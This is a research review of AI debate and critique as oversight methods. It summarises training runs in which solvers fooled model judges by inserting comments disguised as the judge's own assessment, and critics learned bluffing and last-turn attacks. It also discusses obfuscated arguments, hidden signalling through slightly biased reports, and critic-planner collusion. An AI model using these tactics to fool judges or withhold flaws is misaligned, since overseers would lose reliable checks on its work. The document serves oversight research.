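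Suppose a judge approves any solution containing a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in 1 of every 100 solutions. In a test with a fixed model, this weakness lowers the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point. In training, every wrong solution with the phrase gets the full reward, so the model learns to use it more often. Once the phrase appears in 90 of every 100 solutions, the judge approves almost everything. A good result with a fixed model is therefore weak evidence that a judge can withstand this kind of exploitation, which is called judge hacking.

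Earlier work addressed the problem only in part. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by selecting among their arguments, without retraining them. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to score highly on a reward model, but that model was trained on ratings from people who knew where the planted bugs were.

Developers can avoid relying on a fallible judge when a program can check the work, as in much of mathematics and coding. In their 2026 post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that much of what people want from AI systems can't be checked this way. Tests can show that code runs, but not that it will be easy to maintain. For such work, developers can use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge sets the reward.

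A second judge may not reveal the hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before their verdict also scored well with a separate, stronger judge by producing outputs that fool judges. These outputs also earned high scores on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark scored by a model judge. Researchers need tasks with known answers to measure judge hacking reliably.

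### Early training runs with a hidden text

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The model wrote an argument for each of two answers without seeing the opposing argument. Its reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured the answer it defended. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers.

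On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over weaker and stronger debaters, so the rise reflects the judge's training. The debaters became more persuasive, but this had no strong effect on accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge, then kept it fixed while they trained the debater. They fine-tuned the judge because the ordinary version agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time. The debater, a small Llama model, wrote pairs of speeches for the same side and learned to prefer the one that made the judge more confident in the debater's answer. Its share of wins against other versions of itself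 rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers.

Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but judges did not become more accurate. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned what worked on the original judge in particular. The debaters may have avoided this because an opponent's well-supported argument makes an unsupported one look weak. Rebuttals contributed little, since judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which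 neither side could reply.

In both experiments, the model argued for an answer it was given, so training could make it a better advocate but could not improve the answer. In later training runs, the model produced its own answers, so researchers could measure whether the answers improved.

### One model as solver and critic

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (This is separate from the company's 2024 comparison of fixed debaters, which Kenton also led.) They trained a single model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both solver and critic in a proposer-critic debate about competition mathematics. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic saw it and wrote a short critique. The model could reason privately before writing in either role.

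The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed unchanged throughout. On its own, it solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The solver started slightly below that accuracy but soon exceeded it.

The judge considered each exchange eight times, each time deciding whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The critic therefore gained whenever the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver directly for being right. In the main comparison, a solver trained against the same judge without a critic.

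To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

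The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) can reveal a failure that accuracy partly hides. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 68 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 83% and its MCC is 0.53. After the solver learns to fool it, the judge accepts 74 of the right solutions and 23 of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 76%, because most solutions are still right, but the MCC falls to 0.17 because the judge now accepts 97 of the 100 solutions and rarely separates right from wrong.

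Something similar happened in the runs without a critic. The solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver had learned to add comments disguised as the judge's own assessment. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

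With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak. The solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not imitate the judge. This stability matters when there is no answer key, because developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

### How much accuracy the critic added

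The solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. The percentage sounds large because the gap is small. In absolute terms, the gain is about two additional correct answers per 100 problems.

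The 45% is also imprecise. Only one run used the correct answers as its reward, and if that run had peaked one point lower, the recovered share would have been 57%. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate peaked higher than training without a critic, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Comparing peaks also leaves out much of the practical benefit, because finding each peak required the answer key. A developer without an answer key might train the critic-free solver well past its peak and end up with a much worse model.

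But slower learning might explain part of the stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. A solver that changes more slowly will also take longer to learn how to fool the judge. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the solver seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training and its accuracy then held steady. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would help separate the effect of slower learning from the effect of the critic.

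### Limits on critique length and the value of a rebuttal

Debate helped only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The final runs penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers now expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

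A word limit that prevents long bluffs can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. A critic can report a wrong multiplication in 50 words, but it may need several hundred to explain why two individually reasonable steps contradict each other.

Instructions did not work as a substitute for the limit. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and warned it not to mislead the judge. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Critics told to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

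Training with the reward also overcame harmful instructions. A solver told to give wrong answers started with much lower accuracy than one given ordinary instructions, but eventually reached a similar peak. This is encouraging, but the researchers call the test relatively mild. A model that follows a bad instruction may be easier to correct than one that has learned to pursue its own aim.

Letting the solver rebut the critic helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve the problems itself. The critic then mostly bluffed, for instance by misquoting the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. The rebuttal made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the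 normal judge and no rebuttal.

In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals between fixed models but left open whether rebuttals help in training. On this evidence they can, at least when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't detect the bluffing alone. But the solver's rebuttals also became more emphatic and accusatory, so the exchanges were not the careful arguments the researchers had hoped for.

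### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, also trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with less reassuring results. In the longer version of their debate, the critic criticised the solution, the solver replied and the critic responded. With a weak judge, the solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the correct answers.

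But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer respond. The same trend appeared with a stronger judge, but it was slower and less extreme.

The training method can explain why the solver kept improving. It compared the rewards of eight attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between them mattered. For example, a judge might initially accept 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, until the critic's rhetoric lowers these rates to 30% and 10%. The judge would then reject most right solutions, but a right solution would still earn 0.2 more than a wrong one on average. Training would still favour right solutions, though less strongly than when the difference was 0.5. If the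 critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, the solver would learn nothing because every attempt would earn the same reward.

The solver may produce better plans after such training, but when an overseer asks the critic to review a plan, the critic will attack it whether or not it is sound. Wells and colleagues suggest that judge hacking might be tolerable if developers intend to use only the solver's answers.

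The experiment is preliminary. The reported comparison used one random seed, and the researchers had refined their prompts more for debate than for the version without a critic.

### Why the two training runs differed

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, and Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the models' parameters in training.

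| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the solver's model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Maximum length of a critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or solver if there was a rebuttal |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then held near its peak |
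| Judge's reliability | Fell as it rejected more right answers | Stable for much longer |

Easy problems may encourage bluffing because they give an honest critic few chances to win. A critic that wins only by exposing wrong answers can win at most 5% of debates if the solver is right 95% of the time, compared with up to 30% if the solver is right 70% of the time. The critic therefore has more to gain from attacking correct work when problems are easier.

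Limits on critique length seem at least as important as the difficulty of the problems. The DeepMind team's critic won almost every time on the harder problems until the team limited the length of its critiques. Wells and colleagues allowed critiques of up to 768 tokens, several times longer than 150 words.

The judge's strength probably mattered too. The DeepMind critic bluffed more, and more successfully, when the judge was weaker. Wells and colleagues also saw less judge hacking with their stronger judge when the problems and solver were the same.

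Wells and colleagues blame the judge hacking on the rules of their debate, under which the critic always gained from rejection and always had the last word. The DeepMind debates without a rebuttal had the same two features, but the normal judge remained reliable, so these rules don't make severe judge hacking inevitable. They may still make it more likely. A rebuttal helped the weakened judge, which fits the concern about giving the critic the last word.

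No single run distinguishes between these explanations. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat Wells and colleagues' training with a 100-word limit on critiques. If the judge still came to reject correct solutions, the difficulty of the problems or the strength of the models would be a better explanation than the length limit.

### Whether the critic needs training

An untrained critic might be enough if critics are useful mainly because they deter the solver from misleading the judge. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) without training any model. For each question, they had a model write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and recorded how likely the judge was to accept each solution after each critique. They then imitated training by favouring the solutions the judge was most likely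 to accept and the critiques that most reduced that likelihood.

Their method, best-of-N selection, draws $n$ items at random from a pool of $N$, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. The item ranked $r$ from the bottom is chosen with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions and $n = 10$, the solution the judge rates highest is chosen about 18% of the time instead of 2%. Increasing $n$ selects more strongly for solutions the judge rates highly. The researchers can adjust the strength of selection separately for the solver and the critic, which is difficult in a real training run.

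Selecting programming solutions by the judge's score alone led the judge to accept more of them, but fewer were correct. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Selecting the strongest critiques, though, barely improved the solver's accuracy on programming, formal proofs or visual puzzles. A rebuttal round raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, and selecting the strongest rebuttals also made little difference.

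In a follow-up reported in the post's comments, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques of a solution improved the solver's accuracy considerably. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

One published example shows that the most damaging critique can win for a partly wrong reason. A program had to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. The critic tested it on three points in a row, starting in the middle. The first step always reaches one end. The next two steps lead back to the middle and then to either end with equal probability, so the expected number of steps from one end to the other is $E = 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}E$, or 4. Adding the first step gives 5. The program returned 6, which is wrong, but the critic claimed that the right answer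 was 4. The judge rightly gave the program essentially no chance of being correct, but an overseer who relied on the critique to repair the program would have introduced a new error.

Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train the critic together with the model it critiques, because in their preliminary runs debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic.

The selection experiment may have missed benefits that appear with longer training. Its main analysis covered only 28 questions, and its debaters could not reason privately before writing. It also treated each question separately, so a solver couldn't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. The DeepMind results suggest that this matters, because when DeepMind trained on only a fifth of the problems, the reward for convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than the reward for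 correct answers did. A solver may be able to reuse one way of fooling a judge on almost any problem, while each mathematical skill helps with fewer. Countering such tricks might require a critic that adapts to the solver. Gould and colleagues say that their results don't settle whether optimising the critic helps.

### Recognising an error and convincing the judge

None of these experiments shows that training to win produces a critic that finds many more real flaws. The DeepMind critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and its reward stopped rising early in training.

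Kenton and colleagues trained critics against a fixed solver, using the correct answers. They rewarded one critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the contrast resembles the detection-critique gap.

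The obstacle may also lie with the judge. Its verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or it may have tended to keep its initial verdict. It also had instructions to consider only the final answer. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer by luck, so the judge may have to solve the whole problem to be sure, which removes much of the advantage of checking a single flaw. A judge that assessed the reasoning could reject a solution for one faulty step, which is closer to how an overseer would use a critic.

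## What the experiments leave untested about superhuman plans

Suppose an AI proposes a ten-year programme to redesign a country's power grid. In year 3, utilities install large batteries that switch themselves off when the grid's frequency changes too quickly. In year 6, they close the last coal plants, whose heavy spinning turbines had slowed such changes. Each step passes a safety review on its own. But after year 6, one broken power line could make the frequency change fast enough to switch off all the batteries at once and black out a region.

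A plan might have a flaw in how two of its steps combine, with the harm coming years after approval. Such a plan is superhuman if its overseers can't work out these consequences themselves. It has no answer key, and an overseer who is told about the flaw may not understand it. Each of these features sets the plan apart from most of the tasks on which researchers have tested critique and debate.

### Judging a plan without an answer key

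The closest substitute for an answer key is to have experts check a critic's objections, as scientists did for published papers in Kim and colleagues' study. Engineers could confirm the battery problem by simulating the fault, but they might not be able to determine how electricity companies will respond to new prices over ten years.

Without known answers, it is also hard to tell in advance whether a critic will help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends an audit before deployment to check whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. Measuring accuracy requires plans already known to be good or bad. Overseers could run the audit on small, solved engineering problems, but they would have to assume the result carries over to the whole programme.

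One test used documents that resemble plans. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) planted flaws in material from six grant proposals to EPSRC, a British research funder. The model reviewers fairly reliably noticed when a proposal didn't match the funding call, but they largely missed passages that had been deliberately made unclear. All six proposals came from one institution, and the test did not examine whether the proposed projects would succeed.

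### Forecasts and research ideas with known outcomes

Waiting for real outcomes can reveal errors that every model and expert missed. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 do this, but for forecasts and research ideas rather than whole plans.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had three models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Each model gave a probability, read all three forecasts with their reasoning, criticised them and then revised its own. The researchers scored the middle of the three forecasts by its log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what happened, so a lower score is better.

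| Group of three | Information | Log loss before review | Log loss after review | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | .017 |
| Different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | .18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | .14 |
| Copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | .72 |

The only statistically significant improvement was a rise in the typical probability assigned to the true outcome, from 60.6% to 61.8%. It would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four conditions. Criticism may also have contributed nothing to the improvement, since a model could improve its forecast simply by moving it towards the others.

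Predicting which of two research ideas will work is closer to judging a plan. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers whose experiments had shown which idea did better. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. This system was right 77% of the time, while models without the fine-tuning did no better than guessing. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right and panels of five experts got 22. It scored 63.6% on a set of unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training.

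But this system predicts failure without naming a flaw. An overseer using such a system might learn that the grid plan will probably fail but not that the batteries are the reason, and so could not check the warning or repair the plan. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on its own generated reasoning, so that it would write out its reasoning before predicting, its accuracy was only 48%. They suspect much of the generated reasoning was unsound. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that much smaller models can also beat frontier models at this task after fine-tuning. Its dataset contains 11,488 pairs of ideas with known benchmark results.

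A critic of a plan also has to work out which uncertainties matter. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CruxBench* with 293 forecasting questions. Models had to name an intermediate question whose answer would change expectations about the final outcome, and prediction markets showed how much those expectations changed. Weaker models did no better than a random baseline, and all the models fell far short of what was possible with hindsight. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that the best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked a time at random.

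Reber and colleagues ran a related test on forecasts of 59 basketball games. They asked a small model which factual questions its own repeated forecasts would disagree about, then compared its list with the questions on which the forecasts did disagree. After they grouped questions with the same meaning, only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2% if the labels had been shuffled at random. The model had read the scouting reports used in the forecasts, so it did not lack information.

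This suggests that overseers should have a model assess the grid plan several times and compare the reasons it gives, instead of asking it once what might matter. However, a question that leads to different forecasts isn't necessarily a flaw in the plan. Reber and colleagues also leave open how to apply their method to plans, where there is no single number to compare across assessments.

### Combined steps and objections the judge cannot follow

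A reviewer who checks the grid plan one step at a time will miss the battery problem. Checking every pair of steps in a 400-step plan would take 79,800 comparisons, and some failures involve three or more steps. Barkallah and colleagues' method caught an error of this kind in a competition proof by placing a lemma beside the earlier result that it misused. All the relevant facts were in that proof, but the grid plan might never mention that the batteries can switch themselves off, in which case rearranging its text would not reveal the problem.

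Even if a critic finds the problem, the judge must be able to follow the explanation. The closest test of this is the training run in which Kenton and colleagues used a weakened judge. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge became less reliable at about the same rate as the normal judge did without one, though it started out less reliable. This is encouraging, but the weakened judge only lacked room to reason. It still had whatever mathematics it had learned, while an overseer of the grid plan may lack the concepts needed to state the flaw.

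Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes this as a general limit on debate. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in a claim without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. The expert relies on concepts learned from many cases, and an argument that avoids those concepts may be too long for even the expert to check.

### Long arguments with an error nobody can find

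Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test proves that it has prime factors smaller than itself, without finding them. In a slightly tidied version of the illustration, the dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and makes two claims:

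- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to $X$.
- It has no prime factor between $X$ and its square root.

If both were true, RSA-2048 would be prime, so at least one is false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which, because anyone who could answer that question for any $X$ could find a factor. The dishonest debater can respond that the honest proof must also contain an error.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than running the test. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and Barnes and Christiano could construct one for every physics question they were studying. In these arguments, the dishonest debater supports its answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It then supports that claim in the same way, and so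 on. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon contains false claims, but even the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

Suppose the AI defends the grid plan with a 400-step argument in which one step is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding no error in those 20 steps would lower the chance of a flaw only to 49%. The critic may be confident from experience with similar grids that the plan will fail. But it can tell the judge only that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound plan.

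The debates between models barely test whether one false step can be hidden among hundreds, because most were short. Khan and colleagues' transcripts, for example, were at most 900 words long.

### Rules that make the proposer defend a sturdy argument

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes which side has to find the error. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can doubt both claims, and the dishonest prover can't show that either doubt is misplaced.

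An honest prover now needs an argument that survives slight doubts about its parts. If an argument needs all 400 of its steps to hold, and their errors are independent, its conclusion has a 67% chance of being true when each step has a 99.9% chance, but only a 2% chance when each step has 99%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in these probabilities don't greatly affect its conclusion, and they prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. A grid with several independent backups might have a stable safety argument. A sound plan loses if its only arguments are fragile, which the researchers accept as erring on the side of safety.

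There is also a proof that an honest estimator can win against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. (The original definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which has since been corrected.) The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it allows rare failures, and a disastrous plan might be among them.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol whose guarantee holds for each question separately. The opponent can choose a smaller claim to dispute or show that the argument depends too delicately on its parts.

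Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. One debater says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. If the debater had said that 50 papers support the claim, one wrong entry would overturn the argument, but the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The opponent can instead win by pointing out how delicate the argument is.

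The opponent's chance of catching the lie shrinks if each paper's support depends on further claims of the same kind. With three such layers, the chance falls to $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$, and raising it to 95% takes about 190 repetitions. Checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims at the bottom layer.

Both guarantees assume that people judge the final small claims correctly. If people wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, and one rejection were enough to lose, an honest debater would have an 85% chance of losing over 190 repetitions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a procedure that allows for such mistakes and finds the same trade-off, in which each additional check also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. Its guarantee requires a known minimum chance that a check will expose a false claim. Someone reviewing a timetable can ensure this by checking requirements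 picked at random from a complete list, but nobody has such a list of the ways a new grid could fail.

The same paper cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better if it treats human judgements as a black box, assuming nothing about how people reach them. A better guarantee would need a further assumption about human judgement, which experiments would have to test.

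### True arguments that serve another purpose

A debater can often win with any of several true arguments, so it can choose the one that also serves another aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this possibility in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The AI defending the grid plan might correctly show that large batteries are affordable but take all its examples from one supplier. The judge would reach the right verdict about cost but might also come to favour that supplier, though nobody had debated the choice of supplier.

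Holland and colleagues studied a mathematical model of debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any that are too far off. The reports can lean slightly in one direction without provoking a challenge. Suppose the correct probability is always 50%, and the debater reports 52% every time to send one message or 48% every time to send another. If a random draw turns each report into a yes or a no, a single result gives almost no information about the message, but someone who counted the results of 1,000 reports could work it out about 90% of the time.

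The opponent can limit the effect by looking for a lean that persists over several rounds, but this takes extra checking. The analysis measures how much information a transcript carries, which may differ from how much the transcript influences a reader. Holland and colleagues didn't test the analysis on judges. Experiments that record only verdicts would miss any such influence, but researchers could look for it by asking judges, before and after the debate, about related questions that weren't debated.

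### Critics that miss or withhold the planner's flaw

A critic built from the same model as the planner may overlook the battery problem for the same reason the planner did. Suppose each of two critics misses 30% of serious flaws. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss 9%. If they share a blind spot that covers 20% of the flaws, and their other misses are independent, the two together would miss about 21%. Adding more critics with the same blind spot could not reduce this below 20%.

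Some experiments have detected blind spots that models share. Lu and colleagues found that more capable models became more likely to accept wrong answers from models in their own family, and Schneider and Schramm found no benefit when copies of one model reviewed one another's forecasts. In both cases the researchers knew the right answers. If experts have the same blind spot, researchers can find it only by waiting to see the outcome.

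A critic might also notice the flaw and not report it. The planner and critic might collude against the judge, for instance because both favour the plan's approval. Copies of one model might do so without exchanging messages, since each could predict the other's behaviour. Rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejects a plan gives it an incentive to report flaws, but a critic that values the plan's approval more than its reward may still stay silent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge, but treat this as outside the scope of their study.

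None of the experiments on critique and debate could have identified collusion between a planner and a critic with confidence. A test with known flaws would count a critic that deliberately kept quiet about a flaw as having missed it. Measuring the detection-critique gap can show that a critique leaves something out, but not whether the critic was unable or unwilling to mention it. The models also had no evident reason to collude, so their results are weak evidence about models that have one. To test for collusion, researchers could train a planner and a critic to get one kind of bad plan approved, then see whether a critic from another developer exposes it.

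### Debaters who could question a truthful reporter

The truthful reporter in Christiano and colleagues' vault example would help against a critic that withholds a flaw it knows about. If the planning AI had worked out that the batteries would switch off together, an overseer could find this out by asking the reporter. Barnes and Christiano had a similar goal for debate. If a model recommends a plan because of the consequences it expects, they wanted it to disclose those consequences too.

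A reporter could also help with obfuscated arguments, because the overseer could ask it directly whether the region will lose power instead of searching 400 steps for an error. The reporter wouldn't help with a flaw that the AI had missed.

Somebody would still have to think to ask about the batteries, as with the vault's camera, and models often don't volunteer what they can detect. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models and found that they pointed out flawed premises much less often when nobody told them to look. Unprompted, o4-mini did so only 4% of the time. If critics or debaters supplied the questions, the reporter's answers could settle some of the facts they dispute.

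No published experiment appears to have given debaters a reporter to question. The closest thing tested is the use of verified quotes in debates about a story the judge can't see. The judge can trust that the quotes are accurate, but not that the debater chose them fairly. A reporter's answers would have the same limitation, because the debaters would choose the questions. A debater defending the grid plan could ask about 40 harmless components and leave the judge to conclude that the grid is safe. The opponent would then have to ask about the harmful one.

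Choosing questions for a reporter may be harder than choosing quotations from a text. Khan and colleagues' debaters could search the whole story and still sometimes missed the decisive passage, and a debater questioning a reporter has no text to search. If the debater never suspects the batteries, it won't ask about them, even if the reporter would answer honestly.

### An experiment with simulated power grids

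Researchers could bring the tests closer to superhuman plans by using a simulator to determine which plans fail. Models would write ten-year plans for simulated power grids, and the simulator would test each plan under many faults and weather conditions. The flaws would be errors the models made naturally. The researchers would select failing plans whose steps work individually but together cause a blackout after year 5, then mix them with sound plans so that about 15% of the total fail.

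Some judges would be engineers who can't run the simulator, and others would have no engineering training. Each would accept or reject a plan and, when rejecting it, explain what would go wrong. The explanation would show whether the judge had understood an objection or merely deferred to it. Judges would have the same amount of time in each of these conditions:

- The plan alone.
- The plan with the planner's own defence of it, which is open consultancy.
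- The plan with a probability of failure from a model trained on earlier simulations, but no explanation.
- The plan with one critique, from either a copy of the planner or another developer's model.
- The plan with a full debate, which would have to beat the single critique to justify its additional cost.
- The plan with a debate in which each side can put ten factual questions to the simulator.

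In the last condition, the simulator would stand in for a truthful reporter. This is optimistic, because the simulator can show what will happen, whereas a real reporter could disclose only what the AI knows. In separate trials, some critics would have secret instructions to help failing plans pass.

The experiment would need about 93 judgements of failing plans in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of failing plans that judges accept. If 15% of plans fail, that means about 620 judgements in total per condition. The simulator would include only the physics and human behaviour that its designers built in, so researchers should also repeat the comparison on real proposals whose outcomes will become known within a year or two.

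The results would count strongly against critique if judges who read critiques accepted as many failing plans as judges who saw only the unexplained probability, and rejected the same share of sound ones. Stating the flaw would then have added nothing to the decision. It would also count against critique if false objections persuaded judges as often as objections that matched the simulated failure, because the judges would then be relying on the critic's honesty, which they cannot check.
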